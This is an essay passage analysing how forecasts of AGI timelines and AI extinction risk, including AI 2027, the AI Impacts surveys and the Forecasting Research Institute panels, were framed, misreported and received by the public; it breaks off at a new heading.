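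People who followed the field closely seem to have understood that the scenario was not a firm prediction for 2027. In the LessWrong discussion of the review *Thoughts on AI 2027*, one participant said that nobody associated with the project, with perhaps one exception, seemed to expect things to go as fast as in the story. Someone from the project agreed and gave a median estimate of the second half of 2028 for AGI.

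Most other readers could easily have missed the explanation of the date, because it was in a footnote, while the year was in the title and the web address. The footnote also gave no probability for 2027. Its phrase "somewhat longer" fairly described Kokotajlo's median, which was a year after his mode, but not Lifland's, which was four years after 2027.

The main text also gave readers reasons to take the year seriously. The authors said their goal was "predictive accuracy" and gave a month for each milestone. In a box about uncertainty, *AI 2027* describes AI going from mostly doing a research engineer's job to eclipsing all humans over the course of 2027, and calls this "roughly our median guess". The authors presumably meant the speed of that progress, since they added that it could plausibly happen up to about five times slower or faster. But readers who had not opened the footnote had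 good reason to think 2027 was the authors' median year.

### The reported delay

In November 2025, Kokotajlo posted on X that things seemed to be going "somewhat slower" than in the scenario. He said the team's timelines had been longer than 2027 at publication and were now "a bit longer still", at "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". On 22 November the team added a paragraph to the scenario's foreword, saying that they did not know exactly when AGI would arrive and that 2027 had been their modal year. In December they announced a new forecasting model, described in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), and a website where anyone could run it with their own assumptions.

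The news stories that followed were mostly about doom. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The Washington Post's was "The world has a few more years", and Inc's began "AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027". Kokotajlo had not predicted that humanity would end in 2027. Even in the AI 2027 scenario, humanity survives until mid-2030 in one ending and past that date in the other.

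The Guardian's article was more accurate than its headline. The Irish Examiner's version, *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, describes 2027 as a "most likely" guess, mentions that some of the team had longer timelines, and quotes Kokotajlo's post from November. It also says that the new forecast "does not contain a guess for when AI may destroy humanity". The forecast gave later dates for automated coding and superintelligence, and whoever wrote the headline applied the delay to human extinction as well.

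Other outlets made further changes. In the story, the killing happens in "mid-2030", but TechCentral.ie wrote "the mid-2030s", which is about five years later. Capacity's *Former OpenAI researcher pushes back AGI timeline* called 2027 a "central estimate", which most people would read as something like a median. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) described Kokotajlo as a "Leading AI Doomsayer" who was rethinking when humanity would end.

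### How far did the forecast move?

On 27 January 2026, the AI Futures Project published a list of errors in five of these articles. According to the project, the Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror implied that the authors had been confident that AI would reach some milestone in 2027. The Guardian, the Mirror, the Independent and the Washington Post compared the old mode with new dates that were not modes. The same four also mistook the dates on the new website for Kokotajlo's view, although a note beside the dates explained that the website used Lifland's parameters by default.

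The size of the delay depends on which dates we compare:

| Comparison | April 2025 | January 2026 | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated coding: the story against the new model | March 2027 | 2032 | About 5 years |
| Superintelligence: the story against the date in the Guardian | December 2027 | 2034 | 6 to 7 years |
| Kokotajlo's median for AGI | 2028 | December 2030 | About 2½ years |
| Lifland's median for AGI | 2031 | January 2035 | About 3½ years |
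| Most likely year for AGI | About 2027 | 2028 or 2029 | 1 to 2 years |

(When the project has only a year for an old median, it assumes the middle of that year.)

Kokotajlo's median forecast moved later by about two and a half years. The Washington Post compared his new median with his old mode (the single most likely year), 2027, which made the delay look about 40% longer, at nearly three and a half years.

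Mistaking the website's dates for Kokotajlo's own probably caused a larger error. Lifland told AXRP that Kokotajlo's median for automated coding was 2029, whereas the new model's date was 2032. So about three of the five years by which Kokotajlo seemed to have pushed back his forecast came from this mistake. The Guardian's 2034 date for superintelligence apparently came from the model with Lifland's parameters, but Lifland put his own median at about 2036, so 2034 may not have been anyone's median.

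Even someone who knew whose parameters the website used could have misread its dates. The dates came from running the model once with every parameter set to its median value. This doesn't necessarily give the model's median date, which comes from running it many times with parameters drawn at random. Suppose a model has two routes to a milestone, each equally likely to take two, six or ten years, and AI reaches the milestone by whichever is quicker. Setting both routes to their median gives six years. But in five of the nine combinations at least one route takes only two years, so the median is two years.

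The AI Futures Project's December announcement gave two model dates for coding. In one place, it said the new model predicts 2032. In another, it gave the model's median with Lifland's parameters as late 2030, which he then moved to mid-2032 on his own judgement. The two model dates may refer to slightly different coding milestones. A journalist in a hurry had little chance of working out which dates to compare.

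### What had changed?

The AI Futures Project attributed most of the delay to improvements in its model, which had changed its views more than new evidence about AI had. In particular, the new model assumed that AI would speed up AI research less in the years before it could do all the coding. Slower AI progress also contributed to the delay, as Kokotajlo's post in November shows. Many readers probably took the delay as news of that slower progress, when it was mostly a correction to the project's own calculations.

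A forecaster's median also moves later as time passes without AGI arriving, but that effect was probably small here, because only nine months had passed and Kokotajlo had presumably thought AGI very unlikely to arrive in that time.

The word "delays" is also misleading because both men's forecasts had moved much earlier before they moved later. The AI Futures Project listed their past medians along with its corrections. Kokotajlo's was roughly 2070 in 2018 (an estimate based on the 30% chance he gave to 2040), about 2050 in early 2020 and 2027 by the end of 2022. It therefore moved earlier by about 43 years before it moved later by three and a half. Lifland's moved from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025, and the later change to 2035 only returned it to its mid-2024 value.

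### The case against the authors

The AI Futures Project accepted part of the blame. It called comparing its old mode with its new medians "wrong, but tricky", because it had not reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently.

AI 2027's authors could also have conceded that their own wording may have misled journalists. Their December announcement described "a roughly 3-5 year shift in our median for full coding automation". That was the change in their model's output, from 2027 or 2028 to 2032. Lifland's own median for coding had moved by only about two years, from 2030 to 2032, and the new milestone was slightly easier to reach. Because the announcement said "our median", a journalist could have taken from it both the size of the delay and the idea that it was a change in the authors' beliefs.

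The team also chose the title. One critic on LessWrong thought they had put short-term attention ahead of their credibility when 2027 came. Kokotajlo replied that he had not been set on the title. In the team's survey to choose one, his favourite was "What 2027 Looks Like", because he saw the project as the sequel to "What 2026 Looks Like", a 2021 blog post that had held up well. His second choice was "Crunchtime 2027" and his third "What Superintelligence Looks Like". By then he was convinced that the title should be short and contain the number 27. With hindsight, he thought that only his third choice would have been better, though its proposed web address, superintelligence2027.com, also included the year.

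Others defended the title. One commenter thought the alternatives would have attracted less attention, and another pointed out that the scenario is mostly about when powerful AI will arrive, with only about seven paragraphs on what superintelligence would be like. Lifland told AXRP that the name had made people focus on timelines more than the authors expected. He thought this was partly good, because many people came to believe that AGI could arrive soon, as the authors had wanted. But some fixated on 2027 exactly, or were annoyed to learn that it was not the median.

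AI 2027 attracted more attention than its authors expected, and JD Vance, the US vice-president, appeared to refer to it in an interview. The title may well have helped attract that attention, but people drawn to a long forecast by a striking year in its title are probably also the least likely to read a footnote about modes. The authors wanted a wide audience, so they should have expected many readers to know only the title.

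The AI 2027 team also posted a misleading graph of AI's growing time horizons on social media. In 2025 a critic who writes as titotal examined the forecasting model behind the scenario and objected to the graph. Lifland, replying for himself and Kokotajlo, agreed that it was "not closely representative" of the path the model typically produced, even assuming that superhuman coders arrive in March 2027. He apologised, promised to correct it in future, and awarded titotal $500 for finding this and other mistakes.

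Lifland also agreed that readers could have thought the forecast rested only on measured trends, when it also depended on many parameters he had estimated by judgement. He was reluctant to add a prominent disclaimer because he feared some readers would then dismiss the forecast as useless, though he admitted this might be motivated reasoning. His worry was reasonable, but without the disclaimer, readers could trust the forecast more than he thought they should.

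Lifland didn't accept titotal's broader case against the model. Its updated versions had medians of 2029 and 2030 for superhuman coders but still gave them a 25–40% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, which he considered a serious possibility. That is a reasonable defence of writing a scenario about 2027, but a weaker one of how the authors presented it, because readers who saw only the title and the graph could not have known that the chance was below 50%.

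The journalists made errors, and those who visited the site in January could have read the new paragraph in the foreword. But the authors had made AI 2027 easy to misread. They knew in April 2025 that their medians were later than 2027, and could have put "most likely year, though probably later" beside the title with little effort.

### What the authors changed, and what happened next

The November paragraph explained the difference between mode and median in the foreword, so readers no longer had to open a footnote to find it. After the January articles, the authors changed the website to show Kokotajlo's dates by default, because journalists were going to attribute whatever dates it showed to him anyway. That attribution is now correct, but people may take his dates for the whole project's, although Lifland's median for AGI was about four years later.

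The most useful change was a table in the January post. It has separate columns for the most likely year, the median and the model's output with median parameters, and rows for the authors' own beliefs and each version of the model. A journalist can use it to compare old and new medians for the same person and the same milestone.

The forecasts soon shifted earlier. In the interview with AXRP, apparently recorded early in 2026, Lifland said the team's timelines might now be a bit shorter because of the release of Claude Opus 4.6 and the revenue growth of Claude Code. He thought his median for AGI might soon move from 2035 to 2034. In April 2026 the project published an update with earlier dates.

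The delay produced at least eight articles, counting the five that the project criticised and those in eWeek, Capacity and TechCentral.ie. Nobody appears to have made a similar count for the April change, so we can't tell whether journalists cover delays more than forecasts that move earlier. They do report some of the latter, such as Jack Clark's change of mind in October, which NDTV covered.

The project also changed what it was forecasting during 2026, so its forecasts from that year can't be compared directly. In January, the authors' own dates were for what they thought would happen in the world. The dates in the later "Q2.5" update assume that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, which would make them earlier even if the authors had not changed their minds about anything.

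The project has since released another scenario with a year in its title, *AI 2040*. It is apparently the partly prescriptive story that Lifland described to AXRP before its release, in which AGI would arrive in roughly 2030 by default. If so, people who take 2040 as the predicted date of AGI will be off by about ten years.

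## Why do surveys of experts give such different dates?

At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median dates for AGI were about four years apart. Expert surveys can differ by far more, even when one organisation asks the same kind of people two similar questions. In 2023, experts gave dates 69 years apart for two questions that seem to describe almost the same event.

### Every task or every occupation

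AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed people who publish in leading AI journals and conferences four times since 2016. The third survey, in October 2023, had 2,778 respondents. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports that their combined answers gave a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by 2047 and a 50% chance of "full automation of labor" by 2116.

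High-level machine intelligence exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Full automation of labor arrives when, for every occupation, machines could be built to do the work better and more cheaply than people. For both questions, respondents were told to ignore work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. They were also told to consider what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it, so neither date is a forecast of when people will lose their jobs.

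Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task should also be able to do every occupation, or nearly every one. Yet in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date for occupations was more than 60 years later than the date for tasks. Grace and colleagues don't know why, but they point to some differences between the questions.

Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", but this condition can't explain much of the gap. Adamczewski (2024) published the raw answers in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, and the median chance within 20 years was 30% for tasks and 2% for occupations. If the condition alone caused that difference, respondents would have to think a major disruption more than 90% likely within 20 years.

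The order of the questions is a more plausible explanation. Before the question about all occupations, people predicted when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated and predicted its date too. Someone who has just thought about a job that is very hard to automate will probably give a late date for all jobs. People who got the tasks question didn't do this exercise and may have pictured fairly ordinary tasks.

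People may also not think of a job as a collection of tasks. A surgeon has to decide what to do next and respond when something unexpected happens, and a machine might manage each step of an operation without being able to do either. But deciding what to do next is presumably a task too, so a respondent who took "every task" literally should have included it.

Most readers never find out about the later date. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey. Seven reported at least one of the two dates. Six of those gave only the date for tasks, and one gave both. VentureBeat covered both questions in its article, but its headline was about a 50% chance of AI beating humans at all tasks in 20 years.

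### Asking for a year or asking for a probability

AI Impacts also asked every question about timing in two forms. Half of the respondents got fixed probabilities: in how many years will the chance be 10%, 50% and 90%? The other half got fixed years: what is the chance within 10 years, within 20, and within 40 or 50? Here are the median answers that Adamczewski reports:

| Question | Every task | Every occupation |
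|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (tasks) or 50 years (occupations) | 50% | 10% |

AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents to one of two forms of the question, so the two groups should have had similar beliefs on average. Those asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of machines doing every task typically said 20. Those asked for the chance within 20 years typically said 30%, and their median answer did not reach 50% until 40 years.

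When Grace and colleagues combined each group's answers using their own method, the 50% date was 17 years away for respondents given fixed probabilities and 34 years away for those given fixed years. The published date of 2047 combines the two. If AI Impacts had used only one form of the question, it would have published either 2040 or 2057, and nobody outside the project would have known that the other form could give a different date.

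The dates also depend on how the answers are combined. A simple average of the years doesn't work, because a few people give enormous numbers. For the 50% chance of automating every occupation, the median answer was 70 years and the average was about 784,000. Grace and colleagues therefore fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged the probabilities for each year. This gives sensible dates, but it can hide a split, and an average of 50% may then be a probability that hardly anyone believes. Adamczewski found such a split for 2080 and 2100, where the probabilities for automating every occupation bunched near zero and near 100%.

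Framing doesn't always change answers this much. When Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked in 2025 about the arrival of AI systems with subjective experience, question framing made no significant difference. One result on a different topic doesn't refute the gaps that appeared in every AI Impacts survey, but it is a reason not to assume that rewording the question would change the date in every survey about AI.

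### A new survey with old answers

In September 2026 AI Impacts published its fourth survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, the survey's date for a 50% chance that AI could do every task was now 2042, and its date for every occupation was 2098. The researchers still couldn't explain the 56-year gap.

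The respondents answered in December 2024, so none had seen an AI system released in 2025 or 2026. Anyone who read in September 2026 that researchers "now" expect 2042 was reading what they had expected 21 months earlier. The date had moved by five years in the 14 months before that survey, and it may well have moved again since.

Portfolio points out that the time until the 50% date shrank by 27 years, from 45 years in 2016 to 18 years in 2024. Eight of those years are the time that passed between the surveys. The date itself moved 19 years earlier, from 2061 to 2042, mostly between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

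Who answers can also shift the date. AI Impacts emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies, about 10%, which fell to 1,580 after it removed people it had invited by mistake. The researchers think people at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less and less at the venues where AI Impacts finds its names. If those people expect powerful AI sooner than academics do, the published date is later than the field as a whole would give. In the first three surveys, researchers with a first degree from Asia expected high-level machine intelligence significantly sooner than those with one from North America.

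"Sooner than we thought" is true only in comparison with AI Impacts' own earlier surveys. Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* describes a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which experts put the even-odds date at around 2040 to 2050. That survey used a different sample and different wording, but its experts named much the same date as those in the newer AI Impacts survey more than a decade later.

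### "Half of AI researchers see a 10% risk of extinction"

The best-known result of these surveys is about extinction rather than dates. People often repeat that half of AI researchers think there is at least a 10% chance of AI causing human extinction. The claim goes back to the 2022 survey, and its numbers are roughly accurate, but it is less accurate about the outcome the researchers were assigning that chance to.

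AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) asked people who had published at one of two machine learning conferences to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist at some point, and to divide 100% among five long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The survey had a response rate of 17%. Of the 559 people who answered this question, 48% (about 270) gave the last option at least 10%. That 10% was conditional on high-level machine intelligence existing, and extinction was only an example of an extremely bad outcome.

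AI Impacts itself summarised the same answers in more than one way. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reported that the median respondent gave an extremely bad outcome a 5% chance. The average was 14%, because some people gave very high numbers. So a writer could correctly say that the typical researcher put the risk at 5%, that researchers put it at 14% on average, or that nearly half put it at 10% or more.

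Respondents also got one of several questions that mentioned extinction more directly. They asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", which includes futures in which people survive but permanently lose control of what happens to them. Only 149 people answered the first of these questions in 2022, and 162 the second. The 2023 survey had many more answers and a third version:

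| What respondents gave a probability for, 2023 | Answers | Share who gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run outcome, such as extinction, if high-level machine intelligence exists | 2,704 | 38% |
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 47% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 41% |
| Human inability to control AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 661 | 51% |

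"Half of AI researchers" fits the last row best, which is odd because that row describes a narrower event than the second row. Extinction caused by people's inability to control AI is one kind of extinction caused by AI, so it can't be more probable. Different people answered the two questions, and the difference is small enough to be chance. But respondents may also have found a specific story about how things go wrong more believable than a general statement that they do.

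Sceptics have suggested that only a few people answered the extinction questions, or that worried researchers were keener to take part. In *FAQ*, an October 2025 defence of the survey's methods, Grace replies that AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents to different versions of the questions, and that at least 95% of them answered some version of each type. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". She also found that people who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment, the same as everyone else.

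This is good evidence that a worried minority didn't produce the 5%, but weaker evidence that the number is worth much as a forecast. People who could hardly remember thinking about the subject gave the same number as people who had thought about it. Grace wants people to treat the forecasts as only rough estimates, and thinks they matter mainly because they disprove the idea that nobody who works in AI is worried.

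Retellings of the survey vary in accuracy. Time's *Katja Grace* correctly reported that a majority of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to extinction or a similarly severe outcome. BroBible's *Largest Survey Of AI Researchers* wrote that, according to over 1,500 researchers, "there is a 5 percent chance" of superhuman AI causing human extinction. Those researchers are probably the 58% of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome *at least* a 5% chance, and many of them gave it a much higher one. BroBible turned their minimum into an exact figure, left out disempowerment, and wrote "there is", an impersonal phrasing that people tend to read as a sign of calculation or consensus.

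In the survey published in 2026, the median for extinction or disempowerment was 10%, twice what it had been in 2023. Across the three direct questions, however, the share who gave at least 10% rose only from about 47% to 51%. Many people answer with round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so the median can double when a few more of them choose 10%, even if researchers in general have not become twice as worried. The average was 18%, as SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje* also reports, and about a quarter of respondents gave 25% or more.

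Portfolio's summary of the new survey is accurate because it keeps the words "or loss of power" and rounds 51% to half. The popular claim has therefore come closer to the truth since 2022, as long as the person repeating it mentions disempowerment.

### One in 20 or one in 15 million

For very small risks, the answer format can affect estimates more than anything else in the question. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment by Karger and colleagues (2023) at the Forecasting Research Institute, in which college graduates estimated the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100. When they answered with a percentage, the median was 5%, or 1 in 20. When they completed the phrase "1 in …" and saw the odds of some rare events, such as being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million.

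The first answer is 750,000 times the second. Karger and colleagues changed both the format and the examples, so we can't say how much each contributed, though both seem likely to matter. A person who thinks the chance is tiny may well write 1% when asked for a percentage, because 1% feels like a very small number, but 1 in 100 looks enormous next to the odds of being struck by lightning.

The low answers don't necessarily show what people really believe, because the examples may have lowered estimates as much as the percentages raised them. A graduate who has never thought about human extinction from AI probably has no settled belief for either format to reveal.

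Grace and colleagues argue that AI researchers may be less easily swayed because they know the subject and are used to numbers. If percentages inflated the answers of people unused to thinking about rare events, respondents who had thought more about AI risk should have given lower answers, but in the AI Impacts surveys they gave higher ones. However, those surveys asked for percentages, and we don't know what respondents would have said after seeing a list of rare events.

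Forecasts also depend on who makes them. In the same 2022 project, AI experts gave a median 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, gave a median of 0.38%. Neither figure is directly comparable to the 5% from AI Impacts, because extinction by 2100 is a much narrower event than extinction or disempowerment at any time.

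### 2050, if it happens before 2100

Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has also regularly surveyed AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduced these surveys, and *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the answers from April and May 2026. In a section heading, the institute wrote that most experts expected AGI before 2100 and that their median forecast was 2050.

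The institute had asked two things. The first was the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists, and the median expert said 80%. The second was the year in which this would happen, *if* it happens before 2100. The median answer was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Someone who reads only the heading will probably think that experts see a 50% chance of AGI by 2050. To get the chance without the condition, we have to multiply by the 80%:

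| By the end of | Chance if the panel agrees before 2100 | Rough chance without the condition |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

So experts think AGI will probably *not* have arrived by 2050. The right-hand column reaches 50% when the middle column reaches 62.5%, around 2057, so dropping the condition makes the forecast look about seven years earlier than it is.

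These products are only rough, because the 80% and the 2050 are medians from a whole group. The person in the middle on one question needn't be in the middle on the other. Suppose there were only three experts:

| Expert | Chance of AGI before 2100 | Chance by 2050, if before 2100 | Chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| Second | 80% | 30% | 24% |
| Third | 95% | 90% | 86% |
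| Median | 80% | 50% | 30% |

Multiplying the medians gives 40%, but the median expert's combined answer is 30%. With other experts, the result could be too low instead. The institute could avoid this error by multiplying each person's two answers first and then taking the median.

The heading also omits that the forecast is about when a majority of the panel will *agree* that AGI exists. Experts could take years to agree about a system that already meets the definition. To meet this demanding definition, a commercially available AI system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, and cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. A footnote to the same article defines AGI differently, as a system that beats *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

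In most respects this target is still easier than the one AI Impacts set, which includes physical work and requires machines to be cheaper than people. Yet the institute's experts gave a later date, 2050 compared with 2042, even though they answered more than a year later, when AI was better. So the definitions alone can't explain the difference. The two surveys asked different people, and the wait for the panel to agree may have added some years.

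### When a share of votes became a chance

In its first survey, in 2025, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. Its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, originally said that the average expert gave the rapid scenario, in which AI writes prize-winning novels and compresses years of research into days or weeks, a 23% chance.

The institute had asked the experts what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened, not how likely each scenario was. Suppose one expert is certain that AI progress will end up somewhere between moderate and rapid, and that 23% of the panel will call it rapid. Another thinks there is a 23% chance of progress so fast that the whole panel will call it rapid, and a 77% chance that nobody will. Both could answer 23%, although the first is sure that most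 of the panel will choose something else. The people who ran the survey confused the expected share of the panel with the probability of the scenario, which is like confusing a candidate's share of the vote with her chance of winning.

One of the people behind the institute's report at first defended the wording, arguing that it was reasonable to express such answers as the probability that reality best matches a scenario, as long as the words "best matches" were included. After further criticism, partly from titotal, the critic of the *AI 2027* model, the institute changed both the report and the announcement to say that the average expert thinks 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario. The new wording is harder to understand, but it matches the question the experts were asked.

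The critic also objected that the scenarios gave people who expected less than "slow" progress nothing to choose. In the "slow" scenario, AI could do about half of all freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and make a three-minute song as good as a major label's. Household robots could make coffee and load a dishwasher. The critic thought this was already close to AGI.

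The institute's researcher replied that panelists were asked to choose the *best* match, so anyone who expected less progress than the slow scenario described could still pick it, and that the panel was sophisticated enough to understand this. He added that some people had made the opposite complaint, that the slow scenario had already happened. He argued that extra scenarios would have made the survey longer and that other questions covered the full range.

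His reply covers what the respondents could do, but it deals less well with what readers will think. If a newspaper reports that experts consider "slow progress" fairly unlikely, few readers will imagine dishwasher-loading robots. And a respondent who sees so much progress labelled as slow may start to think she has been too cautious. The institute could test whether the labels affect answers by showing half the panel the same descriptions without them.

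### Two dates instead of one

Adamczewski recommends summarising such surveys with two points on the distribution instead of a single year. In his summary of the 2023 survey, experts think automating all tasks or occupations is unlikely (20%) to be feasible by 2048 but will probably (80%) be feasible by 2103.

The two-date version is clearer than "experts expect human-level AI in 2047". It makes plain that the experts did not name a year, and it puts numbers beside the words "unlikely" and "probably".

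It still leaves out how much the experts disagreed. For 2048, a quarter of them gave a chance below 1% and another quarter a chance above 60%. Adamczewski includes those figures in a longer version. He is more confident about showing this range than about any of his other changes to how AI Impacts presents its results.

He also merged the questions about tasks and occupations into one, because he expects readers to remember only one result and doesn't want them to pick the one they like. This is harder to defend. If the 69-year gap comes from wording, the merged dates average the answers to two wordings, and a survey with a third wording would have given different dates. If experts really do expect the two events at such different times, the merged dates don't describe any event. The choice also has a large effect. With the original method and the tasks question alone, the 20% date is 2031,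 17 years earlier than his.

Fortunately the two ideas are separate. A writer can give two dates for one clearly named question. For machines doing every task, that would be 20% by 2031 and 80% by 2110. A range of nearly 80 years may look useless, but it is what the respondents' answers add up to, and "2047" conceals it. (Adamczewski's shortest version, that full automation is "most likely" to become feasible between 2048 and 2103, is worse, because readers can't tell that it leaves a 40% chance of some other date.)

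### What the public is asked

On well-defined questions, the public tends to expect slower AI progress than experts do. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours, as measured by METR. The median date was 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. The groups hardly differed in their forecasts for the end of 2026, when the public expected an 80% time horizon of 3 hours and experts expected 3.4 hours. In May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, which already exceeded the public's forecast for December.

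A looser definition of AGI can produce much earlier dates, even among researchers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports a poll by the website Cybernews of 103 people who had published on AI or contributed to such papers. It defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it was trained for. About 22% (23 people) said that AGI already exists, and another 24% expected it within two years. The sample is small. Still, few people would say that AI already outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every desk job, as the Forecasting Research Institute's definition requires.

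The AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey of American adults leaves the term AGI undefined. Someone who answers "in two years" may expect astonishing progress, or may think AGI means a slightly better chatbot. A 2024 survey in Sweden described AGI to its respondents, so differences among their answers are more likely to reflect different expectations about the future. But the wording of the description could affect their answers as much as the wording of questions affected the AI researchers' answers. If the Swedes and the Americans gave different dates, the reason could be the country, the year or the description, and we couldn't tell which from the dates alone.

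## Do AI forecasts change what the public believes or supports?

Surveys record what people already expect. To find out whether a forecast changes people's minds, researchers have to show different forecasts to different people and compare their answers.

People's understanding of a forecast, belief in it, worry about it and support for a policy can change separately. Someone who reads that Rivera gives her milestone a 53% chance by the end of 2030 might understand what she means but put the chance at 10% himself. He might believe her but not worry, because he retires in 2029. Or he might worry a great deal but still oppose a universal basic income, because he thinks it would waste money. Experiments on messages about AI have mostly measured belief, worry and policy support.

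### Jobs lost by 2026, 2030 or 2060

*Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang, is the most direct test of whether the date in a forecast matters. In March 2024 they randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to four groups. Three groups read that experts expected advances in machine learning and robotics to threaten many kinds of jobs, including those of software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses. Each of the three was given a different year for the arrival of this "transformative AI" (2026, 2030 or 2060). The fourth group, the control, was given no date.

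Participants then estimated when machines would take over their own jobs and other people's. They rated their confidence in those estimates, their worry about losing work, and their support for policies such as a universal basic income, job retraining and limits on automation.

In Menon and Zhang's study, people who read a forecast with an earlier date were generally no more concerned about job loss than the others, and no more in favour of the policies. Taken together, the three groups that read a forecast were somewhat more concerned about technological unemployment than the control group, but their policy preferences were no different.

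These results rule out large effects but not small ones. The abstract gives no effect sizes, but we can roughly estimate what the experiment could have detected. If the four groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people. If half of one group supports a policy, a comparison with another group has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of eight percentage points. It would miss a true difference of three points about four times in five, and three points can matter in politics.

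The dates may also have failed to raise support because participants didn't believe them. According to UC Merced's press release *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), the shorter timelines did not meaningfully change participants' estimates of when job losses would happen. If reading "2030" made the average person expect job losses one year sooner, and support for retraining rose by five points for every ten years sooner that people expected them, the text would raise support by half a point, too little to detect in a sample this size. The experiment is therefore good evidence that one short text with an early date won't win much support for a policy, but weaker evidence about what people would support if they were convinced the date was right.

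Menon and Zhang's participants also answered more than two years ago, when a forecast of mass job losses by 2026 may have sounded far-fetched. In October 2026, a poll of more than 7,300 American adults put overall sentiment about AI at 42 out of 100, which is on the negative side. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that people expected AI to help the economy grow but not to add jobs. The poll used different questions, so it doesn't show how much opinion has changed since 2024, but a forecast with an early date might be more believable now.

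Zhang's earlier paper *No Rage Against the Machines* (2022) also found that the threat of automation does not change policy preferences. But *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, by Golin and Rauh, found that telling American workers the probability of job loss in their own occupation changed their preferences about taxes and government handouts. The results may differ because a forecast about one's own occupation is more personal than one about the whole economy. But Golin and Rauh also gave people a probability, while Menon and Zhang gave a date, and nobody seems to have compared the effects of probabilities and dates in one experiment.

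Forecasts of what AI will do to jobs may affect people more than forecasts of when it will happen. AlphaGalileo's *Perceiving AI as a ‘job killer’ negatively influences attitudes toward democracy* describes an experiment in which some people read about a future where AI replaces human labour and others read about one where it creates jobs. Those who read about AI replacing labour trusted democratic institutions less and were less willing to engage politically with AI. That comparison alone can't show whether reading about job losses lowered trust or reading about new jobs raised it.

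### How the finding changed as people retold it

Menon and Zhang report in their abstract that shorter timelines generally did not increase concern about job loss, but according to the press release these timelines made respondents "slightly more anxious". The abstract is right, as the results given later in the release show. People who read that the breakthrough was imminent were "not significantly more alarmed" than those who read a distant date, and only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss. The release's writer probably knew that the forecasts, taken together, had raised concern, and attributed the increase to the shorter timelines.

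The release has other mistakes of this kind. According to its headline, people "don't worry" about losing their jobs to AI, but the experiment tested whether a text made them worry *more*. People who are already very worried may not become more so. A caption describes the participants, a sample of adults, as "surveyed workers" and the automation of jobs as an "AI-takeover timeline".

ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears* reported that the 2060 forecast produced more worry than the 2026 one, but the release had said only that 2060 was the one date with a significant effect. With groups of about 610 and answers split evenly, a rise of six percentage points over the control group would be statistically significant and a rise of five would not. If the 2060 text raised worry by six points and the 2026 text by five, their effects would be practically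 the same, but only the first would count as significant.

According to the release, the researchers thought a forecast of 2060 might have seemed more credible than claims of imminent disruption. It is also possible that all three texts raised worry slightly and that only one effect reached statistical significance by chance.

Political scientists have also overgeneralized the finding. *AI labor politics* cites Menon and Zhang's paper, alongside Zhang's earlier work, for the claim that AI does not generate a "rage against the machine". Menon and Zhang tested how people responded to a few paragraphs about future job losses, and people who lose their jobs to AI may react differently.

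### Do warnings of extinction distract from present harms?

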